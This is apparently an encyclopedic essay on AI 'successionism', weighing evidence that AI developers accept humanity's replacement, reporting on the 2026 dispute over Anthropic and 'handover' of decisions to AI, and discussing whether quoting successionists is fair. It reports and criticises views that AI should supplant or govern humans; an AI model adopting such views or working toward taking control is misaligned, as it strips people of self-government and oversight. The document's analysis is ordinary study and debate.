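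The word "secretly" also fits the evidence badly. Sutton and Faggella gave their opinions to a national newspaper. Lanier described private conversations, but he told Price about them second-hand and without naming anyone.

Landymore's article is more careful than its headline. He repeats Lanier's estimate that the number of believers is small and points out that Sutton is not "calling the shots" at the big technology firms, though he leaves out Price's sentence about a niche position. He evidently worked from the essay itself, because he quotes a passage missing from Slashdot's extracts and gives 2015 as the date of Musk's party, where Slashdot gives 2017. The exaggeration therefore arose between the text and headline of a single article, rather than building up as one website copied another. Anyone who saw only the headline in a social media feed would have missed every qualification.

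Landymore wanted readers to be alarmed that "technological misanthropy" had a foothold in AI, but he did not ask governments to do anything. He thought the talk of cosmic destiny was convenient for the industry because it had nothing to do with the harm AI was already doing, such as damaging the environment and spreading surveillance. Pause campaigners usually give a different reason for worrying about successionists, which is that the machines successionists imagine might be built.

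### Accounts of private conversations

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, relayed an anonymous account in an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett. He said a friend had interviewed many of the people at the very top of AI companies and reported back to him and some others. A blogger transcribed part of the interview in *The most important summary of Tech Lord motivation for A.I*.

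According to the friend, many of these leaders, when pressed on why they build AI, say that the future is already determined, that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend thought they were really driven by an emotional wish to meet the most intelligent entity they had ever encountered. He said they expected to die either way, so they preferred to light the fire and see what happened.

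If the account is accurate, it is more serious than anything Sutton has said, because people who predict and welcome replacement run the companies building the technology that might bring it about. But Harris names neither the friend nor the leaders, so nobody can check the account and the people it describes cannot reply. He also does not say how many of the leaders gave all three answers, so the friend's summary could combine several people's remarks into a philosophy that none of them holds in full.

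Bartlett called it "the perfect description of the private conversations". This is some further evidence, because he knows people in the industry, but he gave no names either.

Harris then passed on a story about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. The co-founder was asked to choose between stopping and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies and an 80 per cent chance of utopia. According to Harris, he said he would clearly accelerate. Bartlett said he had heard almost the same thing from a friend who had talked to the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Both stories may be about the same man, in which case they are not independent.

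A person who takes that gamble is risking everyone's life in the hope of utopia, which is different from wanting AI to replace people. Harris objected that nobody had consented to let "six people make that decision on behalf of 8 billion people", which applies in both cases. He was discrediting self-regulation, so the difference hardly matters to his argument.

Ruxandra Teslo doesn't name the resigned AI company employee she describes either, but she spoke with him herself. Her claim that many people in San Francisco think like him is weaker, because she had moved there only three weeks earlier. She used the conversation to argue that even hopeful visions of the future leave people little control over their own lives.

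### Samuel at the Worthy Successor symposium

The Vox writer Sigal Samuel went to see successionists at an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. She describes it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The "actually" in the title is aimed at readers who doubt that such people exist. Her hosts let her attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

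One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel could use the remark to show that the room was full of successionists, while a sceptic could cite it as evidence that Faggella thought there were very few elsewhere.

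Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. He said, "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it." A biologist at the table wanted people to merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through the change. Samuel also reports that some guests did not call themselves successionists.

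Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. She notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Carson and Samuel also attended. Samuel's judgement and Price's description of successionism as a "niche position" can both be true, because a view with few supporters can still have influential ones.

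She also cites Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, for putting "e/acc" in his social media profile and investing in Guillaume Verdon's company. She cites Sam Altman for telling Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Altman was boasting about speed, and someone could want to build AI faster than anyone else without wanting it to replace people.

Samuel calls for a new humanism, a positive account of what people should want their species to become. She rejects humanism that treats human nature as fixed, because people have always changed themselves, and she agrees with successionists that people will not stay the same for a million years. But she objects that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us." She also warns that several technology leaders who have embraced successionism want to escape the control of democratic governments and have won influence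 with the Trump administration. She later discussed the article on The Gray Area, in an episode about how the movement borrows old religious ideas of salvation.

### Quoting Musk and Altman

For years Musk had told the Page story with himself as the defender of humanity. In 2026 writers began to quote him the way they quoted Page. In February, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, described Musk as seemingly not very concerned about whether humans survived, and as someone who would be satisfied if AIs were conscious and intelligent. Two months later Musk testified that Page had said almost the same thing. Mowshowitz was interpreting Musk's remarks, however, while Musk claimed to be reporting Page's answer.

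On 5 October 2026 Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, said that Musk's endgame was finally clear.

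In an earlier post, Musk wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is a bootloader. That was a prediction, but he later welcomed the result by calling it a success. He still did not say what should happen to people afterwards, so Marcus's version states something Musk left open. But Musk owns an AI company, so his opinions are better evidence of motive in the industry than Sutton's.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, used the post to ask Marc Andreessen and another X user, Brian Chau, whether they believed Musk was right. Agreeing would confirm what campaigners say about the industry, while disagreeing would mean admitting that a leading AI developer held a view they rejected. A question like this can rebut the claim that "nobody wants this" without implying that everyone does.

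Writers have treated Altman less carefully. In a 2017 blog post he suggested that people could either be a bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He called the merger probably the best case. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* says in its subheading that he thinks extinction is a best-case scenario. The writer reasons that a complete merger would leave no biological humans, and notes that Altman once said he would love to have his brain uploaded. But Altman had also counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a kind of merger, though the writer does not accept it as a real one. The subheading therefore presents the writer's inference as Altman's opinion.

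The Guardian quoted the same blog post and Musk's earlier remark, but drew a more modest conclusion. It used them as evidence of motive, arguing that such beliefs help to justify developing AI in a way that is "at best, indifferent" to what ordinary people need. A blogger reproduced much of the article in *Beware of the New Silicon Valley Wannabe Transhuman Gods Amongst Us* to rally readers, and called the technologists crazy and evil.

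Oligarch Watch opens with three of the remarks in its own paraphrase, without saying who made which. It then describes them as "anti-human beliefs" that a small group of oligarchs has "shared or validated", a phrase that covers both people who made such remarks and people who merely approved of them. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* is similarly unclear about Page. It places him in a group of people who are not bothered by human extinction and says that "some" of them hope to bring it about, but does not make clear whether he is one of those.

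### Turning the quotations on safety advocates

Torres applies the same method to people who warn about AI. In October 2026 Torres named some of the people who are overlooked in discussions of successionism because they want transformed humans, rather than separate machines, to supplant our species. Torres counts Altman among them, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that superintelligence could kill everyone. Torres's evidence includes a remark in which Yudkowsky wondered whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

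A week later Torres quoted an open letter in which Scott Alexander objected to banning smarter-than-human AI forever because that would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander wanted to give scientists time to solve the alignment problem first. Torres still counts him as favouring human extinction in the long run. Another writer, Will Solfiac, was shocked that so many people in AI safety would prefer a utopia run by AI to carrying on without it.

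Alexander's letter shows that he opposes a permanent ban, but not that he wants people to disappear. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist could still fairly object to his position. Campaigners who quote successionists can therefore expect critics to look for similar remarks by the campaigners' own allies, some of whom have written a great deal about a posthuman future.

Torres says the right response to these ideas is debate and persuasion. Torres also claims that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by AI or other digital beings. This is a good rallying line, but it does not come from a poll.

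### What the campaign groups ask for

The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI base their demands on danger and consent. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) describes the institute's October 2025 appeal as a call from scientists, policymakers and actors to pause superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable.

None of the three groups' formal demands depends on what Page or Sutton thinks. The groups could make the same demands even if every AI developer were devoted to humanity. Their staff and volunteers may still quote successionists in speeches, videos or leaflets.

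The writer Jasmine Sun finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance when prominent people do not even agree that humans should stay in control, according to Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview. Sun argues that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs can influence decisions that affect everyone. Campaigners could use this argument against self-regulation without claiming that most AI developers are successionists, but they would have to show that successionists are among the few who make the decisions.

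## How common is the view inside AI companies?

Nobody has measured how many people at AI companies would accept or welcome humanity's replacement. The most useful number is an informal estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that between 1 and 10 per cent of AI developers are comfortable with causing human extinction. A larger group seems to expect a handover of authority to AI systems. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who work in the industry or write about it, some of whom work for competitors of the companies they describe.

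### Critch's estimate

Critch, who has a post at the University of California, Berkeley, began working on the risks of AI in the early 2010s. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) wrote that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of some other goal. He thought that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, felt this way. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

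This range covers both developers who would accept human extinction to achieve some other goal and those who welcome it because they think people do not deserve to survive. Critch does not say how many of his colleagues belonged to each group.

Critch also defines a successionist narrowly, as someone who foresees that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. Someone who wants AI to govern a living and comfortable humanity doesn't count. But people can become successionists in this sense without any theory about the future of intelligence. Critch lists selfishness and short-sightedness among the causes, and compares such people to tobacco companies and to oil executives who ignore global warming. Other causes on his list are closer to the views of Sutton or the e/acc writers, such as thinking of AIs as humanity's children or being willing to sacrifice humanity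 for a transhumanist future.

The people Critch talks to are not a random sample of AI developers. Because he is known for worrying about extinction, he probably hears more opinions about it than most researchers do, which could make the view seem more common than it is. But some successionists may prefer not to confide in him. If he had spoken to 300 people, 1 per cent would be three and 10 per cent would be thirty, which fits his word "many" better. He does not say where these colleagues worked, so his estimate is for the whole field, not the staff of the leading companies.

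The estimate also supports a plan in which Critch has a stake. He put the chance at about 35 per cent that humanity would lose control of an early, highly capable AI and die as a result. He added another 50 per cent for a slower process in which the economy stops serving people and starts serving machines. He expected successionists to drive this slower process, because those who tolerated it would gain power from it until it killed them too. Making AI obedient would not help, since an obedient AI would do what its successionist owner wanted. His remedy was to strengthen industries that serve only living things, above all healthcare, and he had already co-founded a healthcare company with this danger in mind. That is no reason to think he invented the estimate, but it does give him an interest in it.

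A commenter on the post doubted that a small minority could have so much effect. The commenter wrote that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder problem would be getting them to agree that it was coming and on what to do about it. Critch would presumably answer that these people would lose their power gradually, before they agreed on anything. A more accurate count of successionists would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much a small group can do.

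Other estimates have even less evidence behind them. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, referred without a source to "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who think it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity, as if the figure were established. In a discussion of *Given extinction worries, why don't AI researchers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter claimed, also without a source, that a "significant minority" of AI researchers regard extinction as a benefit, as long as digital minds flourish afterwards.

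| Claim | Who made it | Whom it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 per cent, perhaps 10, are comfortable with causing extinction | Critch | AI developers | Conversations with hundreds of colleagues |
| 5 to 10 per cent find it acceptable for AI to supplant people | A commenter on Astral Codex Ten | People in AI development | None given |
| A "significant minority" think extinction would be a benefit | A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum | AI researchers | None given |
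| Few believe it, but they hold influential positions | Jaron Lanier, to David A. Price | AI researchers he meets | Talk at dinners and parties |
| It is "not a fringe view" | Sigal Samuel | People who work on AI or AI policy | A symposium for successionists, and other reporting |

These claims are not five independent pieces of evidence. The commenters may have been repeating Critch or each other, and Samuel met the successionists she mentions at one of Daniel Faggella's symposia, where they were easy to find. Lanier and Critch are more useful sources because both describe what colleagues told them directly. Both think successionists are a minority.

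### What surveys of researchers ask

Researchers have often surveyed AI experts about how likely extinction is, but nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about whether they would find replacement by AI acceptable or good.

The best-known polls come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed the field three times between 2016 and early 2024. It asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, reports that half of those who answered the third poll said 5 per cent or more, but argues that the framing of the question makes such outcomes seem more credible than they are.

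Even with perfect wording, the answers, like those in the 2022 survey that Lovely cited, would show what researchers predict, not what they want. A researcher who answers zero might still be a successionist, perhaps because he expects people to merge peacefully with machines and does not count that as extinction.

A survey could answer the question if it described each outcome separately and asked whether respondents thought it likely, tolerable or desirable. It would have to guarantee anonymity, because employees might fear for their jobs if they admitted to welcoming human extinction. It would also need a large sample from the leading companies. If 3 per cent of their staff were successionists, a poll of 300 employees would find about nine, and another nine who misread the question or answered as a joke could double that number.

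### Reports of a common expectation

There is better evidence that people at AI companies commonly expect machines to run most of the economy. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of an October 2026 column, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein says he has many times heard a vision in which there are no jobs and governments distribute the profits of fully automated production to everyone as a high income.

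Klein's example is Jacob Coxon, a whistleblower who warned on The Daily Show that AI might kill everyone. When the host, Jon Stewart, mocked the "future utopia" that AI developers promise, Coxon interrupted to say that he believed in it and expected there to be no jobs at all. The usual labels fit him badly, because he fears extinction but looks forward to an economy run by machines in which the money goes to "real people".

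Klein illustrates what people would give up in such a utopia by imagining a red button offered to Americans. Pressing it would make China far more powerful than the United States and make Americans richer than they have ever been, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they could never take back the control they had given up. In the vision he has heard at AI companies, AI would have the power that China has in this example.

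Klein is a named journalist reporting what people have told him, so his account is stronger evidence than the anonymous story Tristan Harris passed on about company leaders. However, he does not name the employees or say how many he has spoken to. His account is good evidence that the vision is familiar inside AI companies, but it doesn't show how many people there would press the button.

### Ball's silent consensus

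Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before becoming head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the expectation is widespread but that few people say it aloud. He gave a lecture about it at Harvard on 22 October 2026, and OpenAI published a version as *The Silent Consensus*. He had taken up the subject by August, when *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched a company blog on how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency.

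Ball thinks the technology industry has plenty of hopeful visions of new machines, from flying cars to fusion reactors, but no hopeful vision of its future institutions. He says the vision he comes across most often, which he would not call positive, ends with the loss of human primacy. People usually whisper it, if they express it at all, and more often they only imply it.

This could happen even if nobody wants it. In Ball's example, the company's AI systems negotiate contracts and allocate capital. They outperform human competitors even when those competitors use AI, so waiting for a person to make a decision slows the company down with no benefit. Once companies everywhere have given up control for this reason, the market may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, and political power could follow economic power. Ball says people might benefit tremendously if the machines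 valued them, but he also describes futures in which a few people hold extraordinary power or everyone loses influence.

The argument depends on the premise that human involvement would only slow a company down. A person who checks an AI's work might also catch mistakes, reassure customers or satisfy a court that somebody is responsible. If so, companies that kept people in charge would have a selling point. Governments could also require a human decision in certain matters, so that every competitor faced the same delay. Critch recommends such laws. But companies in a country without the law would avoid the delay, and their rivals elsewhere would demand the same freedom.

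Some people inside the industry already describe a pressure like this. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, saying that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations which bet on AI have done best for decades. Whatever their original goal, he says, they end up speeding AI's arrival and "giving more of oneself to it". Ruxandra Teslo told the New York Times that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Both statements are resigned, since people who welcomed the outcome would have no reason to want to be stopped.

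Ball alleges some endorsement but more resignation. In his essay, competition drives people to give up their primacy even if nobody approves. According to a critical account of his lecture in The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, he said that many people in the industry assume that AI making most decisions for people is the "best case scenario". That is closer to endorsement, but someone can regret an outcome and still call it the best available. He told Axios in November, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." He does not say in any of these accounts that his colleagues want people to die.

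Ball gives no numbers, and a silent consensus is difficult to test. If it includes people who never mention handover as well as those who whisper about it, almost any workplace could seem to confirm the claim. His essay discusses the technology industry in general, but he told Axios that the view was extraordinarily common "in AI safety circles". OpenAI has its own safety researchers, but those circles are especially close to its rival Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and presented the new company as more cautious.

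Ball answers the consensus with what he calls "human chauvinism". He argues that people should keep control of civilisation because they built it, even if AI systems one day join the conversation. He thus defends something close to what Page reportedly called speciesism. According to The Harvard Salient, he suggested restricting some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer objected that this could give a monopoly to a small number of companies, presumably including OpenAI, and that Ball valued people merely for being human and overlooked their capacity for virtue. OpenAI says the essay reflects only Ball's views, but OpenAI still has a commercial interest in the subject, since a company that the public associates with human control may find it easier to attract customers and avoid hostile laws.

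Ball and Critch describe similar economic futures, but they disagree about who would cause them. Critch thinks a minority of people who tolerate extinction would drive the process. Ball thinks owners who love humanity would face the same pressure as those who despise it. If Ball is right, removing every successionist from every AI company would not prevent a handover.

### What Axios reported about Anthropic

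By November 2026 the leaders of rival companies were speaking publicly against handover. Early that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was responding to Anthropic's breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem.

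Neither man named Anthropic. On 25 November, *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that top executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that a consensus had developed "among some employees" that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it.

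The word "should" makes this a claim about endorsement as well as prediction. The claim is also vague about numbers. Some employees at any large company will agree on almost anything, and a consensus among them could mean five people or five hundred. Mills does not say how many sources she had or whether they worked at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that "top AI executives" was largely code for a line that often came from OpenAI. He offered no proof, but Mills's article does quote Altman and Ball, who both work there. If her sources worked for a rival, they might have been passing on gossip.

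Mills also reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it was feeding a public backlash of the kind Governor Wes Moore of Maryland expressed that week. These executives may dislike how their rivals talk about handover more than handover itself. Altman's own phrase was about a sales pitch, although he had also said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

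To connect the staff's opinions to Anthropic's leader, Mills collected remarks by Dario Amodei, its chief executive. They range over several subjects:

- In a February 2026 interview he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society had had time to adapt.
- He argued in the same month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
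- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and would be "ordering humans" around.
- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people.

The remark about research is a prediction. Those about safety and weapons concern particular tasks, although few tasks are more serious to give a machine than deciding whom to kill. The passage about the economy comes closest to describing a handover of control, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented it as one possibility and suggested that human values could guide the distribution. Mills also quotes him as saying there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then make worse decisions.

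Supporters of turning some decisions over to AI gave Mills the example of self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less if statistics show that software drives more safely. The argument works well for driving because nearly everyone agrees on what a safe journey is. But people disagree about what a government should aim for, so a machine cannot be uncontroversially better at governing.

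The article's most striking evidence is an old Anthropic slide that describes a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills called it a product vision slide that had come out in litigation. Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy, and doubted that the whole company had approved it. Garrison Lovely attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and gives a longer version in which Kaplan asks what the company's vision for a better world would be in 5, 10 or 15 years. The words about the god are in parentheses, next to a joke about infinity. They look like shorthand for an idea his colleagues already knew, or a wry joke about it. Either way, someone senior at Anthropic thought a ruling AI was a recognisable answer to the question. The slide does not show that the company adopted the idea, and a god in a box would presumably still be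 under somebody's control.

Mills and AFP both attribute the prediction that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors" to Elon Musk, not to Altman. Neither quotes the full sentence or says where he made the remark, so anyone who wants to use it should first find a recording. In 2025 Musk said more directly that in the long run "AI's gonna be in charge", as quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism*. Both remarks are predictions, and Musk has also backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up, which is hard to reconcile with simply accepting such a future.

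### Amodei's denial

Amodei answered on X the same day. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters, he said, have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he thought the same argument applied "word for word" to AI. He added that he had defended many unpopular opinions in public and would have defended this one too if he believed it.

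Mowshowitz checked the denial against Amodei's earlier public statements, drawing on his own knowledge and Anthropic's model Opus, and found it consistent with them as far as he could tell. Opus is not independent of Anthropic, but Mowshowitz has followed Amodei's statements closely for years. He considered the Axios article uncharitable because everyone who uses AI lets it make some decisions.

The denial concerns what Amodei believes, while Mills had reported what some Anthropic employees believe, so both accounts could be true. Anthropic's spokesperson did not address the employees' views either. The spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains Claude, its AI model, not to undermine human oversight. There is also public evidence that other Anthropic staff reject handover. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined the company in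 2024, disavowed the consensus that Ball describes. Another, Evan Hubinger, had written in September that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, which he plainly meant as a warning.

Amodei then distinguished AI running the world from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought critics often confused the two. He said his view of automating such tasks was mixed because it could save many lives but also destroy jobs, and society might want to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt. He was especially cautious about using AI to build more powerful AI without human supervision, and said Anthropic did not expect this to be safe.

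The distinction answers the charge that he wants machines to rule. It is a much weaker answer to Ball, in whose account people lose their primacy as tasks are automated. Negotiating contracts and allocating capital are both tasks. A society could keep its elections and ministers while companies automated one decision after another, until elected politicians had little left to decide. Amodei suggested that governments might slow some deployments, which shows that he sees part of the problem, but he did not say where the limits should be.

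In the documents for its stock market launch, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each new version directly speeds up the next, according to the Straits Times report. This does not contradict Amodei's promise of human supervision, because engineers can still supervise code they did not write. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government on how much of this work they have automated. Such reports would reveal more about a handover than employees' opinions do, because a company's records show who makes the decisions.

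Amodei also attacked his rivals, writing that some AI chief executives repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. He dismissed this as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he said Anthropic's approach to automating tasks was not fundamentally different from theirs. If that is true, Altman and Wang cannot claim to be protecting people from a danger that only Anthropic creates, and Anthropic cannot claim to be safer than its rivals in this respect.

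In these remarks, Altman and Wang did not name anything their companies would refuse to automate. Five days later, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, which partly answered the charge that it offered only slogans. But the proposal would not stop a company from automating the tasks in Ball's example.

All three companies had money at stake. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares fell below their launch price on the day of the dispute. Its chief executive therefore had good reason to deny quickly that he wanted AI to run society. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic for customers and staff, and gain if people believe it would hand them over to machines. These incentives don't make any of the statements false, but they do make chief executives' public declarations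 poor evidence of what their staff privately think, whichever side they take.

### Lovely's reply

Garrison Lovely thought the argument over handover had missed the more basic question of whether to build the technology at all. In his newsletter, Obsolete, he argued that a democratic process would have to begin with that question for a technology this important. He wrote that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with Amodei's aim of replacing human workers with machines, and that nobody had voted for that aim or would if given the chance. Lovely has a forthcoming book on the same subject, also called Obsolete, so he also gains from attention to the dispute.

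He used Amodei's words as evidence. Amodei has described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". In February he said that legislatures might one day help write the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, but that they are too slow to involve now. In September he told CBS that democratic governments might share oversight of the technology, and that this would take years. But he has also said that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses could exist as early as 2027. If both timetables are right, the technology could arrive before democratic control of it.

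Anthropic has asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's principles. Lovely called this "dressed up 'market research'" because the company decides whether and how to use the answers and never asked people whether the technology should exist.

Someone could reply that nobody voted for the car or the internet either, and that elected governments are free to restrict AI whenever they choose. Lovely's best answer is that Amodei himself compares advanced AI to a national security threat of historic size. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who was first to build nuclear weapons and merely open to governments having some say in their use.

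Lovely asked Amodei five questions, including whether any public would vote to let AI build its own successors and whether he disavowed Kaplan's slide. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published them.

Lovely's argument doesn't require Amodei to be a successionist. A company that replaces workers takes away their income and bargaining power, but humanity may still govern itself. Replacing workers threatens that self-government only if people who lose their economic power later lose their political power too, as Ball fears.

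Lovely is open to handing some decisions to machines. He accepts that it might be unethical to let a person operate if robots became better surgeons than people in every respect. He can see how someone might extend this to all of society, as Iain Banks did in his Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds govern contented people. According to Lovely, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all cited these novels as a guiding vision. But he distinguishes between individuals who choose to give particular decisions to machines and a small group of technologists who make that choice permanently for everyone else.

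## Is quoting successionists a fair argument or a caricature?

Campaigners can fairly quote a successionist to show that the view exists and that a particular person holds it. The quotation becomes a caricature when they use it to describe people who do not share the view, such as AI developers in general. Many cases fall in between, where a writer quotes someone accurately but leaves readers to guess how many others agree.

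### Nutpicking, weak men and straw men

In August 2006 the American blogger Kevin Drum held a contest to name political writers' practice of searching blog comment threads for a few "wackjobs" to present as proof that liberals were crazy. A reader called BlueMan won with "nutpicking". Drum announced the result in Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*, calling the practice lazy and self-refuting. He argued that if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence anyone can find of some kind of madness, it cannot be very widespread.

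People now use the word "nutpicking" more broadly. In *Nutpicking (nut + nitpicking/cherry-picking)*, Popik gives the example of a reporter who goes to a political rally of several hundred people and films the only sign with a swastika on it. The sign is real, but the report misleads viewers about everyone else at the rally.

A straw man is different because it misstates what an opponent thinks. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on faulty arguments, one philosopher suggests changing how a conference handles job interviews, and another replies that it would be wrong to abandon the system completely, although nobody had suggested abandoning it.

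In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described how a critic can mislead people without misquoting anyone. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises their idea as picking a relatively weak opponent and so giving a false picture of the whole debate. This form of the straw man fallacy is now known as the weak man, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* breaks it into three steps. The critic selects the weakest argument the other side really makes, defeats it, and then draws a larger conclusion about that side. For example, someone might refute the claim that eating local food saves much fuel, then declare the whole local food movement ridiculous without considering its other arguments about fertiliser and farm incomes.

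Nutpicking misleads people about who is typical, while a weak man misleads them about how good the other side's case is. A campaigner can do both by quoting one foolish extremist, but can also do just one. For example, Sutton's views may be unusual among AI researchers, but he argues for them more carefully than most successionists do.

Quoting a minority, or starting with a bad argument, can be fair. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives another example, in which two people are discussing arguments against gay marriage and one mentions a blogger who feared it would allow him to marry his box turtle. She does nothing wrong, because she does not pretend that this is the best argument on his side. The tactic becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to end a discussion too early or to suggest, without good reason, that opponents are not worth listening to.

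Whether quoting Sutton is a weak-man argument depends on whose case the campaigner is answering. He is one of the best people to quote in reply to someone who says that AI ought to succeed humanity. But quoting him is a weak-man argument against a company that opposes regulation because it might delay new medicines or help China, since the company can make both arguments without wanting anyone replaced.

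### The charge that critics caricature e/acc

Supporters of e/acc were already complaining of caricature in December 2023, when Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. The technology writer Mike Solana objected that e/acc was not a cult, or even a movement, but "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". On that view, its critics had mistaken a joke for a doctrine. Mowshowitz replied that memes do not come with manifestos or badges of loyalty in people's social media profiles.

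Mowshowitz also made the more serious accusation that Beff Jezos advocated actions he thought would probably kill everyone, and believed this would be good. Mowshowitz added that surveys showed perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed that position, and that most of the others wanted people to survive.

One reader posted a response from a friend, who called such accusations "smears". The friend argued that people in e/acc can value consciousness more than the human species and still expect humans to live. The friend said they trust markets to steer AI away from killing people, because killing people would destroy enormous value, and called this "alignment by default". In the friend's view, the critics had worked out what they thought e/acc's premises implied, then attributed that conclusion to people who rejected it.

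Verdon's words partly support the friend. In an interview published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely AI was to kill all or most humans. Verdon refused to give a probability because he thought the world was too chaotic for anyone to estimate one. He said that when he asked people who predict doom to describe how it would happen, their account often included a highly unlikely step. He most feared that a few companies and a government would control AI and use it to oppress everyone else.

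Verdon's reasoning is not very reassuring, because a world too chaotic for anyone to predict extinction is also too chaotic for anyone to predict survival. But he calls the chain of events unlikely, so he does not think that his actions will probably kill everyone, and Mowshowitz's accusation misstates what he believes.

Verdon also caricatured his critics, telling Fridman that more neurotic people imagine futures in which everything goes wrong and mistake this for unbiased forecasting. Jan Kulveit, on the other side of the debate, faced a similar complaint about *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which explains successionism as a way for people who build AI to relieve their discomfort about its dangers. A commenter thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit accepted that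 he could have used several ideologies as examples. Another commenter defended him, arguing that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous and that it helps to know how someone comes to think that way.

### Why a few people may be enough

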